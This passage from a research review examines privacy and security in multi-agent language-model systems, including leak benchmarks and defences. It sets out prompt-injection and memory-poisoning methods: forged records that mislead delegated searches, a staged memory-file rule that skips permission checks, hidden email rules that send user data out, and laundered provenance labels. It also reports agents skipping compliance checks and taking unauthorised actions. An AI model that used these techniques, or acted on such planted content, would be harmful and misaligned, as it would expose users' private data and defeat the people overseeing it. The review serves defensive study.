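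More importantly, Paul and Nandy count an attack as successful when an agent does something outside its role. That includes sending data out, but also skipping a compliance check or corrupting a result, and they do not report these separately. It is also unclear where an attempt begins. They assume that the attacker controls only the content that agents read, but they describe one of the four attacks as the work of an agent that the attacker has already compromised. If 31 per cent is the chance that a second agent follows a compromised first one, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is lower. Paul and Nandy presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The figure does not measure how often data leaks, but it is reasonable evidence that agents often follow instructions hidden in one another's messages.

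### Tests on models from 2026

OMNI-LEAK tested five models from 2025, while Triedman et al. and Paul and Nandy tested models from 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several generations of models, so the reported percentages are outdated as estimates of current risk. The remaining question is whether the mechanism still works in stronger models.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested a staged attack on two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They asked each orchestrator 180 questions about invented facts whose answers were in a store of files. They also planted forged records among the genuine ones to support a wrong answer. A careful reader could notice two flaws in each forgery. It was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

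In Claude Code, Opus 5 accepted the false answer on one of 180 questions when it searched the store itself and the store held five forgeries. Wang and Mannby then removed its access to the files, so it had to rely on a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to search them, and it accepted the false answer 75 times. It never did so when another copy of Opus 5 read the files, so delegation alone does not explain the failures. Codex showed a similar pattern with a different forgery, a note signed by a supposed senior archivist. GPT-5.6 Sol never accepted the false answer when it read the files itself, but did so on 44 of 180 questions when the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra read them for it.

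Claude Code's logs contain the reports that the orchestrator received, so Wang and Mannby could check what the smaller model had left out. When Opus 5 opened the five forged files itself, it pointed out the missing reference line every time. Haiku 4.5's reports included that warning in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus 5 accepted the false answer in 21 of those 96 cases, and in 54 of the 84 where the warning was missing. This is the best evidence so far for the explanation that Naik and colleagues offered, but it is a correlation, and losing the warning made no clear difference for the archivist's note. Opus 5 also seems to give less weight to a warning in Haiku 4.5's report than to one it finds itself, since it accepted the false answer in more than a fifth of the cases where the report included the warning.

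The title overstates the result somewhat. Haiku 4.5 working alone accepted 136 of the 180 false answers, so Opus 5 caught many of Haiku's mistakes. Strong models were not always safe by themselves either. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 172 of 180 when the forgery was a simple correction notice. Wang and Mannby acknowledge that delegation adds a risk only where the stronger model would have noticed the forgery. The attack also failed in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with one quick search.

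Their study measured wrong answers and put no private data at risk. They also found that the models resisted explicit instructions in every setting they tested, which suggests that OMNI-LEAK's texts, which are all demands, might be less effective against current models. But *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in six coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5, outside text that one agent delegates to another can reach the second agent as if it were the user's own request. The successful attacks included breaches of confidentiality.

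*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol orchestrated several smaller agents, one of which was working towards the attacker's goal. Over three sessions, the user added a harmless rule to a memory file, extended the rule to skip permission checks on system directories, and asked to see the system's password file. The orchestrator had one agent write the rule and another verify it, but the second agent checked only the rule's wording and position in the file, not what the rule would allow. In the final session, the orchestrator asked two agents to assess the request before acting, and did not open the password file.

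## Audits of what agents tell one another

Agents can share too much private data with one another even when nobody attacks the system. To measure how often this happens, researchers log the messages agents exchange during ordinary tasks and search them for private data the task did not require. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent in a healthcare system that gave the user an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent that handled verification. An audit that checked only the confirmation would have missed the leak.

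### A vault of 29 private fields

Each of the benchmark's 1,000 scenarios combines a task, such as booking a follow-up appointment, with a "vault" of private data. The scenarios are split equally among healthcare, finance, law and general corporate work. The median vault has 29 fields, such as diagnoses, account numbers and salaries, and the task needs three of them. Two experts in the relevant profession rated every field, and a field is allowed only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it. Any other vault field that appears in a channel the audit covers counts as a leak.

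The seven channels are the final output, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. The main results cover the final output, messages between agents and shared memory. Five models from 2024 carried out each task both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker. After 21 runs timed out or produced incomplete records, 4,979 paired traces remained.

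The search for leaks has three tiers. The first looks for canaries, which are unique marker strings planted in the vault. The second looks for recognisable formats, such as card numbers and diagnostic codes. In the third, a small language model checks whether a passage paraphrases a vault field, and a similarity score above 0.72 counts as a leak. On 1,000 labelled test segments, the three tiers together flagged about 5 per cent of the clean segments and missed about 7 per cent of the leaks.

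The judge has to detect most of the leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that 82 per cent of leaks were paraphrases, such as a remark that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" in place of the diagnostic code. That share comes from only 226 classified detections, although about 3,430 traces leaked, and they do not explain the gap. They also call their leak rates lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks, but this ignores its false alarms. False alarms are probably few, since an expert who reviewed 100 detected leaks confirmed 94.

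### Leak rates by model

The table gives the percentage of traces with at least one leak when two agents did the task. The last column counts traces where the output had no leak but a message or the shared memory did.

| Model | Final output | Messages | Clean output, internal leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 28.1 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9 | 67.8 | 41.3 |
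| GPT-4o mini | 41.2 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 96.2 | 48.7 |
| All five | 27.2 | 68.8 | 41.7 |

Shared memory leaked in 46.7 per cent of traces. When a single agent did the same tasks, its output leaked private data 43.2 per cent of the time, more often than the output of two agents did. El Yagoubi and colleagues concede that the coordinator's more structured instructions may explain this difference. They also say that using two agents raises total exposure by a factor of 1.6, from 43.2 to 68.9 per cent, but this compares one channel with three. A single agent has no messages to other agents to audit.

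The models differ far more in how often their messages leak than this average suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's messages leaked less than a third as often as Mistral Large's. GPT-4o leaked fairly little to users but about as much as GPT-4o mini to another agent, which suggests that how much a model leaks to users is a poor guide to how much it leaks to other agents. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62 to 86 per cent of cases. These leaks are potentially more serious than leaks between agents, because a tool may belong to another company.

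### What output audits miss

Audits of final outputs missed about 60 per cent of the traces that leaked. Of all traces, 68.9 per cent leaked somewhere, and 41.7 per cent leaked internally while the output was clean, so the share missed was 41.7 / 68.9. According to the abstract, these audits "miss 41.7% of violations", which understates the result because 41.7 per cent is a share of all traces, including those that did not leak.

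In the same figures, messages leaked in 68.8 per cent of traces and at least one of the three channels leaked in 68.9 per cent, so nearly every trace with a leaky output also had a leaky message. An auditor who read only the messages would have found almost all the leaking traces, and would have found no more by also reading the shared memory. But the software recorded only whether each channel leaked, not which fields. A message might contain a diagnosis and the output a home address, so the overlap does not show that data travelled from one to the other. AgentLeak therefore cannot measure transitive leakage, because that would require following one piece of data along its path.

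### Leaks with and without an attacker

Half of the scenarios had no attacker, and messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of the traces from those scenarios. With a weak attacker, who could plant hostile content for the agents to read, messages leaked in 70.6 per cent of traces. With a strong attacker, who could control a tool or an agent's role, the rate was 66.3 per cent. The attacks therefore made little difference to how often messages leaked.

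This weakens two of the paper's other results. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that 79.9 per cent of attacks succeeded, but they count an attack as successful whenever any private field leaks through any channel. Most of these runs would presumably have leaked without an attack, and the paper does not subtract that baseline.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested four frameworks on a separate sample without attackers. Messages leaked in 28 to 35 per cent of those runs, compared with 68.8 per cent in the main run. They attribute the difference to the attackers in the main run, but the main run leaked just as much without them. The sample used to test defences has a similar discrepancy. With no attack and no defence, its internal channels leaked 31 per cent of the time. Its outputs leaked 48 per cent of the time, compared with 26.6 per cent in the main run. They say they chose tasks for this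 sample that invite disclosure, which would explain the leakier outputs but makes the low internal rate harder to understand.

The framework may be part of the explanation. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reused 485 of the scenarios and found that leak rates differed by a factor of 150 between frameworks with the same arrangement of agents. If the framework does contribute, the 68.8 per cent figure describes one experimental set-up and is a poor estimate for any other. They also used a different model as judge, and with it the 0.72 threshold caught only 81 per cent of leaks in a labelled sample, while a threshold of 0.50 caught 94 per cent with no more false alarms.

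### Is it a leak if a colleague reads it?

The two agents in AgentLeak work together on one task, and nobody outside the system reads their messages. The 68.8 per cent figure is therefore how often one agent exposed information to the other, not how often anyone outside the system received it.

El Yagoubi and colleagues anticipate this objection and appeal to the principle of data minimisation, which requires an organisation to use and share no more personal data than a task needs, even internally. They cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "minimum necessary" standard in US health privacy law and Quebec's Law 25. They separate three levels of harm: a breach of the minimisation policy, a raised risk of a later breach, and an actual breach of confidentiality. Their benchmark measures the first and the conditions for the second, and they explicitly do not claim the third. The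 risk of a later breach is real because messages end up in logs, and an attacker who takes over one agent gets whatever the others have told it.

The reply justifies counting exposure, but the paper counts it strictly. A typical vault has about 26 fields that the task doesn't need, and a trace counts as a leak if any one of them appears in any message. The paper also gives two incompatible rules for what counts as a leak. Its formula exempts the fields that the task needs, but its table of definitions treats all vault data as unauthorised for internal sharing. Under the table's rule, a message that gave a scheduler only the patient's name would count as a leak.

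Ogundoyin and Ikram object that the benchmark defines leakage without regard to who receives the data. Suppose O, the orchestrator in the invented company, needs the finance director's salary for a budget. O should then be able to read H's note in M, but P should not, and a single list of allowed fields applies equally to both.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by labelling whether the task needs each fact and, separately, who may see it. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11 but not that the reason is a medical appointment. The benchmark has 265 scenarios in which several employees share a group of agents and there is no attacker.

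Its results also show that over-sharing persists in current models. It tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and strongly instructed all of them to protect privacy. When each employee had their own agent, between 10 and 34 per cent of the facts that an employee should not see reached that employee's agent. The rates were 10 to 13 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 13 to 17 per cent for Astra. These figures are not comparable with AgentLeak's, because they are shares of facts and AgentLeak reports shares of traces. Gupta and colleagues also count a fact as leaked if it leaks in any of three runs, which raises the rate. Human reviewers agreed with only 81 per cent of the labels for who may see what, so some of the violations are debatable.

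The agents mainly struggled to judge relevance. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol as a single agent, the information it gathered included personal facts unrelated to the task 0.2 per cent of the time, private details attached to a fact it needed 36 per cent of the time, and facts that seemed relevant but should not have affected the decision 43 per cent of the time. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's scripted conversations, which used an older open model, agents revealed the protected value in 26 per cent of the turns that probed for confirmation, but in less than 3 per cent of any other kind of turn.

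An auditor who reads only messages can miss leaks through memory. Gupta and colleagues gave agents running GPT-5.6 Sol both private stores and a shared one. Under the strongest privacy instruction, the share of inappropriate facts in messages fell from 9.9 to 6.4 per cent, because the agents looked things up instead of asking one another. But the share of facts exposed to the wrong person, counting both memory and messages, rose from 15–28 per cent to 36–50 per cent, depending on the instruction. In AgentLeak, by contrast, auditing memory would have found no additional leaking traces. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) measures exposure separately from leakage to an observer, and also treats memory as a special case. Data in memory leaked almost every time, while leaks through other channels were frequent but often partial.

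### Masking the messages

Filters on the final output do not protect internal channels. In AgentLeak's defence sample, an output filter cut leaks in the final output from 48 to 1 per cent but left internal leakage at 31 per cent. An instruction to respect privacy cut output leaks to 19 per cent but internal leakage only to 29 per cent, so the agents seem to have applied it mainly to what they told the user.

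El Yagoubi and colleagues built an interceptor that masks private fields in messages and memory, and tested it on 120 scenarios with the CrewAI and LangChain frameworks. Internal leakage fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, but task completion also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly because some agents needed data that the interceptor had removed. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, strict settings stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, and only 35 to 65 per cent of tasks succeeded.

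The interceptor was given the contents of the vault and the list of fields each task needed, which together determined exactly what to mask. In a real deployment, a company would lack this information and would have to detect sensitive data in free text and decide what each task requires, which are the hard parts of the problem. The trial shows that masking can work with nearly perfect information, but that even then it disrupts some tasks.

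Masking the messages also left leakage in the final output almost unchanged, at 8.1 per cent, down from 8.2. If private data usually reached the output through messages, masking should have reduced this leakage too. The agent that wrote the output may have had the data from the start. Few outputs leaked in either condition, so the trial is inconclusive, but it gives no evidence that less exposure between agents leads to less disclosure.

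### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

In compositional leakage, facts that are harmless on their own reveal something private when combined. Suppose H posts the invented company's total wage bill in M each month, and O notes there that the finance director left at the end of May. If nobody else's pay changed, subtracting June's total from May's gives the director's monthly salary. An audit that searches each message for the salary would find nothing.

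In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether agents give away pieces of information that reveal something private when combined. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second can match them to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, has no diagnosed heart condition, and is probably worried about his heart.

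Patil and colleagues wrote 119 scenarios of this kind, with both sensitive and harmless conclusions to draw. Without the harmless ones, a defence could score perfectly by refusing every question. The questioner was always Qwen3-32B, an open model, and it received a correct plan for which agents to ask and what to ask them. The test therefore measures how well the other agents protect the secret from a questioner that already has the right plan. Patil and colleagues regard the result as an approximate upper bound, although a more capable questioner might combine the answers more reliably.

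The study compared six ways for the agents to decide whether to answer. In the simplest, each agent reasons step by step about its own data. A second adds a list of sensitive combinations, and a third adds the questioner's earlier queries. In the "theory of mind" defence, the agent also estimates what the questioner already knows and wants. In self-voting, one agent decides several times and refuses if any of those decisions is a refusal. In the collaborative defence, the agents pool their records of the questioner's queries and the answers given, then vote, and a single vote against answering blocks the answer.

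The first figure in each cell is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed to learn the secret, and the second is the percentage of harmless ones in which it got the answer.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| With list of combinations | 36 / 76 | 34 / 67 | 76 / 64 |
| With list and query history | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
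| Theory of mind | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| Self-voting | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
| Collaborative | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no real protection. Against Qwen3-32B, the questioner reached 69 per cent of both the secrets and the harmless conclusions, so the agents apparently did not distinguish between them. Patil and colleagues describe the other 31 per cent of sensitive cases as blocked, but about as many harmless questions also failed, so many of these blocks were probably ordinary mistakes. GPT-5 did distinguish secrets from harmless conclusions, and the query history helped it much more than it helped the other models.

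Patil and colleagues conclude that the collaborative defence strikes the best balance, judging by the average of the two percentages. It had the highest average only on Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.8). Self-voting scored slightly higher on Qwen3-32B (78.7 against 78.4), and the list with query history scored highest on GPT-5 (78.0 against 77.2). With 119 scenarios, differences this small mean little. The clearer finding is that every defence that blocked more than 80 per cent of sensitive questions also blocked or spoiled roughly 30 per cent or more of the harmless ones.

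All the defences except the simplest depend on the list of sensitive combinations. In a real organisation, someone would have to write that list, and the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of tables. Twenty tables form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The collaborative defence also creates a risk that Patil and colleagues do not measure. Its pooled records contain answers the agents have already given, so every defending agent can read, in one place, the fragments that the company had kept apart.

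*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes the general problem as unsolved. A requester who may read each of several sources is not necessarily allowed to see a conclusion drawn from them together, and agents may discover new sources during a task, so nobody can list the combinations beforehand. The paper cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are each harmless but together violate security policy. The attack had a 71 per cent success rate, but across only 14 scenarios.

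A single agent can also cause this kind of leak. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests 1,000 cases where one agent combines the results of several tools and infers something that no single result contains. Ogundoyin and Ikram studied a different task, detecting an inference within one channel, and found no successful reconstructions in 2,954 attempts after rejecting 22 that their judge had flagged. Their test did not combine evidence from several agents, so their result doesn't contradict Patil and colleagues.

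An outsider may also be able to piece together private facts without asking an agent for them. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies agents that research a question using both a company's private files and the web. Someone who can see an agent's web searches may infer private facts from the whole series, even if each search looks harmless. Six open models often leaked company information this way, and training them only to do the research better made them leak more.

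## Shared memory and false corroboration

Shared memory can supply both a secret and false permission to release it. H, the human resources agent in the invented company, may release a salary because it reads in M that someone approved the release, and may be unable to find out who first made that claim. Provenance is a record of where information or authority came from and who passed it on. Without it, H can mistake a stranger's claim for company policy, or several rewordings of that claim for agreement among independent sources.

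### How a note loses its source

Suppose a stranger submits a ticket claiming that the board has approved publication of the finance director's pay.

1. S, which reads the tickets, writes in M that a customer claims the board has approved the publication.
2. The system condenses M to save space. Its summary lists the director's pay among the items approved for publication and leaves out the customer.
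3. Weeks later, O plans a post about the company's finances and asks H for figures.
4. H finds the entry, treats it as a company decision and writes the salary into M. P reads it there and publishes it.

S's note was accurate, and the summary shortened it in an ordinary way, but a stranger's claim ended up with the board's authority. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this memory provenance laundering. In their example, a web page contains a line about resuming a certain workflow. The agent's summary keeps the text that triggers the action but labels it "user workflow memory", which removes the reason to distrust it.

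This is one form of memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants information in an agent's memory that the agent later relies on. The planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a document that describes re-entering Wi-Fi credentials at a certain web address as "standard procedure". The agent stores this as network policy, and a filter that looks for commands finds none. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for testing agents, includes among its examples of poisoning a false record of prior user approval, the kind of entry that H reads.

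A poisoned entry can also lead an agent to write a true one. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a help-desk agent that reads a log entry from a phishing address claiming that a user called Bob is a verified administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator rights and records that he has them. In a later session, the agent trusts Bob because of that record. The record is now correct, so checking it against the system would not reveal the fraud.

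An agent can lose track of where information came from even without long-term memory. Coding agents periodically compress a long session into a summary so they can continue. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that this step is mandatory and must process everything in the session, whereas a memory manager chooses what to store and could reject an entry.

### How well poisoned entries work

Xu and colleagues had six small open models from 2023 and 2024 write memories from outside text, then tested whether an agent with those memories took a high-risk action that no user had authorised. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with banking, travel and office tools, between 96 and 100 per cent of the memories described the outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. With the largest model, the agent took the unauthorised action in 49 per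 cent of the AgentDojo cases and 93 per cent of a set of synthetic cases. The prompt asked for helpful memories and did not tell the models to record how trustworthy their sources were, so these rates apply to a design without safeguards.

Summarising made the attack harder to detect but no more effective, since agents that stored the raw text already took the unauthorised action every time in both sets. A content filter cut the success rate on the synthetic cases from 93 to 20 per cent, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions. It made no difference against attacks that used more indirect wording.

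In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) measured whether private data actually reached an attacker. The attacker sends one email containing a hidden rule to a user whose assistant reads the inbox and keeps a long-term memory. The assistant stores the rule and acts on it only when the user later mentions a sensitive topic, such as tax or health. It then emails the user's message to the attacker. Das and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if all the private data in the message arrived.

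An automated search produced the emails. In each round, a language model wrote eight variants, which were tested on a copy of the assistant, and the better ones replaced the weaker. The search stopped after 40 rounds or when it found a perfect attack, and the final tests used a separate environment. Across four memory designs, the attack succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85 per cent with GPT-5-mini, even after 100 ordinary sessions. These rates apply to an attacker who knows the system prompt and the memory design. The test had only one user and one agent, so it shows that a stored rule can cause disclosure much later, but not that the rule spreads between agents.

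Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested an attack on memory shared by a team of agents. The team keeps records of tasks it completed successfully. A malicious member helps the others reach the right answer but adds a false statement along the way, and the team stores both in its record of the task. The attacker needs only the rights of an ordinary member. On three benchmarks, the attack worked substantially better than earlier insider attacks, and auditing the memory only partly prevented it. However, the planted content was misinformation and did not request private data.

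*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how a false entry affects its readers. Six agents worked for six rounds with a shared store, and a rule decided which of their claims the store admitted. A separate agent then answered a question using only the store. Li and colleagues ran 100 set-ups on each of four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 5. When the store held one false claim and nothing true to contradict it, the answering agent repeated the false claim in 97 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

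The agent had no other source. It declined to answer whenever the store was empty, so it could evidently admit to having no answer, but it did not question an entry when there was one. It did better when the store also held a true entry, giving only the false value in 15 per cent of cases, though it often gave both. With three or more false entries beside one true one, the rate rose to 42 per cent. This suggests that repetition matters, but by the paper's counts the 42 per cent figure rests on at most 32 cases, all from one type of scenario.

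### When another report adds nothing

In 2002, Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one participant creates many identities. If a system gives each account one vote, someone who opens ten accounts can cast ten votes. Checking identities would stop this, but it wouldn't stop four genuine agents from each rewording the same ticket. Both cases produce Sybil corroboration, which is apparent agreement among several identities or reports that rest on one source.

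Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines the problem by what a report contributes. Let Θ be the fact in question, such as whether the board approved the release. Let *R* be the reports already received and *Z* a new one. The new report is redundant when

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0.

The left side is conditional mutual information, which measures how much *Z* reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has *R*. It doesn't depend on how *Z* is worded or who wrote it. Suppose three analysts predict a bankruptcy, one from the accounts, one from the bank payments and one from interviews with suppliers. Each adds information. If all three instead relied on the same credit-rating report, the second and third may add nothing, however different their arguments sound.

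Bara then proves that one cannot, in general, tell from the text of the reports which case applies. Suppose two notes both answer yes to a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the second note is a copy, the probability of yes remains 0.70. If the notes are independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability of yes is then 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

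The reader sees the same two notes whether they are independent or one copies the other. Any rule that uses only the notes must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong by at least 0.072, half the gap between the correct answers. More notes widen the gap. Five copies still justify 0.70, while five independent notes would justify about 0.986. Similar wording can suggest that one note derives from another, but no rule based on wording can be right in every case.

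A shared source does not make every later report worthless, since one agent may notice what another missed. Bara models this with two kinds of error. The source differs from the truth with variance σ², and each agent adds its own reading error with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the precision of *m* reports (the inverse of their combined error variance) is

*m* / (ν² + *m*σ²).

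As *m* grows, the precision approaches 1/σ², because rereading a document cannot correct its mistakes. If each report had a separate source, precision would grow in proportion to *m*.

### Thirty-two reports from one memo

To test the model, Bara had a small language model read invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue. Each memo gave one segment's revenue directly and the other two through a percentage and a growth rate, so the agent had to calculate the total. A statistical formula then combined the agents' estimates into a posterior, a probability distribution for the true revenue given the reports. Coverage is the share of cases in which the posterior's 95 per cent interval contains the true revenue, so it should be close to 0.95.

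The naive formula treated every report as independent. Its coverage was 0.940 with one report but fell to 0.263 with 32 reports from the same memo, because the extra reports narrowed the interval without making the estimate much more accurate. In a second test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. The naive formula's coverage was 0.400 when all 16 reports came from one memo and 0.927 when each came from a different memo. The loss of coverage therefore came from counting dependent reports as independent, not from the number of reports itself.

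A formula that accounted for the shared memo did much better, with coverage between 0.850 and 0.940. Its coverage was still too low because the agents tended to make the same mistakes. Bara estimated the correlation between their reading errors at 0.719, and a formula that allowed for it had coverage between 0.940 and 0.953. With these estimates, 32 reports from one memo are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Bara chose the correction for correlated errors after the simpler formula had failed, though he estimated the correlation from separate data.

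The results come from one small model and one kind of synthetic document. Formulas, rather than a language model, determined how much to believe the reports. The results show how far copied reports mislead a system that counts them as independent, but not whether an agent such as H counts them that way.

### Can a store recognise copies?

Merging similar notes before counting them may not prevent false corroboration. Bara tested this approach on sets of four reports, using a program that grouped them by the similarity of their written explanations. Changing only the wording of the explanations raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Increasing the number of real sources from one to four raised it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The wording came from artificial templates designed to cause grouping errors, so the program might make fewer errors on ordinary reports.

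Li and colleagues compared rules for admitting claims when one agent received a false claim and a copy of it. The table shows the percentage of final answers that repeated the false claim.

| Rule for admitting a claim | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as an official register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Majority vote of cited sources | 88 | 85 | 78 |
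| Language model as judge | 63 | 67 | 73 |
| Two sources after merging near-duplicates | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Official source types only | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Two sources, with the true record of copying | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from 40 set-ups, or 20 in the last row. Merging near-duplicates stopped exact copies but not reworded ones, which language models usually produce. The rule that accepted only official sources failed once the copy had an official label. An entry in M that reads like board policy would pose the same problem for H if the store accepted its label without checking it.

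Only the rule with the true record of copying resisted all three versions, and a real system would have that record only if it had tracked provenance from the start. Even with that record, the rule admitted 95 per cent of false claims that had a second, independent source. A complete provenance record can show that two sources are independent, but both sources may still be wrong.

Stricter counting also excludes useful knowledge. Across all scenarios, the rule that merged near-duplicates admitted 12 to 31 per cent of false claims and only 5 to 13 per cent of true ones. Many true claims had only one source, or a second source that resembled the first.

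### Five notes for one salary

Suppose H releases a salary when it judges that someone with authority has probably approved the release. Such approvals are rare, so H starts with odds of 1 to 20 that one was given. Suppose also that a note reporting an approval is three times as likely to appear when the approval is real as when it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this factor of three, called the likelihood ratio, once for each independent note.

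M now holds five notes. S recorded the claim, O listed the release as an open task, P mentioned the approval in a draft, the summary repeated it, and O cited it in a progress report. If H treats them as independent, the odds become

(1/20) × 3⁵ = 243/20, or about 12 to 1.

That is a probability of about 92 per cent. But all five notes come from one ticket, so H should multiply only once:

(1/20) × 3 = 0.15 to 1.

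The probability is then about 13 per cent. A stricter threshold would give little protection. Three notes are enough if H acts at better than even odds, and five are enough if it requires odds of 10 to 1. An attacker who knows the threshold can send more tickets, and ordinary agents may supply the extra notes without further effort from the attacker.

Odds of 0.15 to 1 are still too high. A likelihood ratio of 3 might be right for a note from someone who attends board meetings, but a stranger can send the ticket whether or not the board has approved anything. The right ratio for the ticket is therefore close to 1, so the odds stay near 1 to 20. If H knows the source, it can correct both the number of notes it counts and the weight it gives each one.

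The link from false corroboration to disclosure is an inference. Das and colleagues showed that a poisoned memory can cause disclosure, and Bara showed that copied reports produce false confidence when a formula counts them. Neither measured how the number of copied approvals affects how often an agent releases a secret. H also may not update its beliefs as the calculation assumes. It might discount repeated notes, or accept the first note without needing the other four. The second possibility is quite likely, because nearly all uncontested entries were accepted in Li and colleagues' tests. In that case, false corroboration would matter mainly where a store requires several supporting sources or where another entry contradicts the claim.

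Li and colleagues examined how agents repeat what they read. When they stopped agents running Claude Opus 5 from reading the shared store, the number of claims per set-up fell from 8.3 to 2.2, so most of what the agents wrote had followed from reading one another. But false entries hardly changed, at 28 with reading and 27 without. The store admitted everything in this test, so extra agreement could not affect which claims got in. It remains untested whether agreement would affect admission under a rule that counts support.

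*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. One of its attacks plants several untrusted items in memory to imitate a consensus, and the actions at stake include sending data out. But the paper groups the results for sending data out with those for payments, purchases and settings changes, and it does not compare planting several items with planting one. A direct test would keep the ticket fixed, vary the number of rewordings in M from one to five, and count how often H releases the salary. It would also need a condition with five real, independent approvals, because otherwise an agent that always refused would look secure.

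### Memory that keeps its source

Provenance-bound memory attaches a source to each entry and limits what the entry can authorise. It is a form of memory governance, a less developed part of the field. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on the lasting state of agents and found more research on storing and retrieving that state than on governing it.

In Xu and colleagues' design, the platform records the source of each entry in a field that the language model cannot change. A claim in a summary then has no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. Repetition by other agents does not add authority, so five notes that trace back to a stranger's ticket have no more than the ticket itself. Before each action, a program compares the claim's authority with the action's risk, and sending data out requires a recorded confirmation from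 the user. In their tests, no unauthorised high-risk action passed this check.

The protection depends on which actions count as risky. Their policy allows outside text to support an action that only reads, so H could look up the salary because of the stranger's ticket. The check would apply only when an agent tried to send the salary out. If the company did not classify writing a note in M as an outward effect, the other agents would see the salary before the check applied.

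Louck's design adds a way for outside information to gain authority, but only if at least two independent trusted sources support it or the user authorises the exact action once. In his tests on eight models from 2024 and 2025, attacks that disguised an untrusted source succeeded 68 per cent of the time without a defence and never with his. The defence still allowed every legitimate action that had proper support. In a related test, removing the way to gain authority cut task success from 96 to 77 per cent.

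Louck also used a program to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the design, with three memory entries and up to two sessions. Untrusted information did not improperly authorise an action in any of them. He added a machine-checked argument that each step preserves this property, but the extension to memories of any size relies partly on reasoning by hand.

The proof assumes that the system labels every source correctly, so the system must authenticate the channel each item arrives through. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, the system labels whatever arrives through it as trusted. Louck requires two independent sources partly for this reason, but someone must still decide which sources are independent. As Bara notes, a provenance record cannot rule out a common cause that nobody recorded. For example, two company registers that copy the same spreadsheet would count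 as two sources. Louck also excludes memory shared between agents, which is the situation in M. The label on the ticket would protect H there only if it survived S's note, O's task and every later summary.

In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trust only what the user has typed or confirmed on screen. Untrusted content stays hidden from the main agent, which handles it by reference. They prove two properties for a single user and check the core proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user typed or confirmed for that tool. The second, a form of noninterference, is that hidden content cannot make the agent behave differently between two runs in which the user sees the same things and makes the same decisions.

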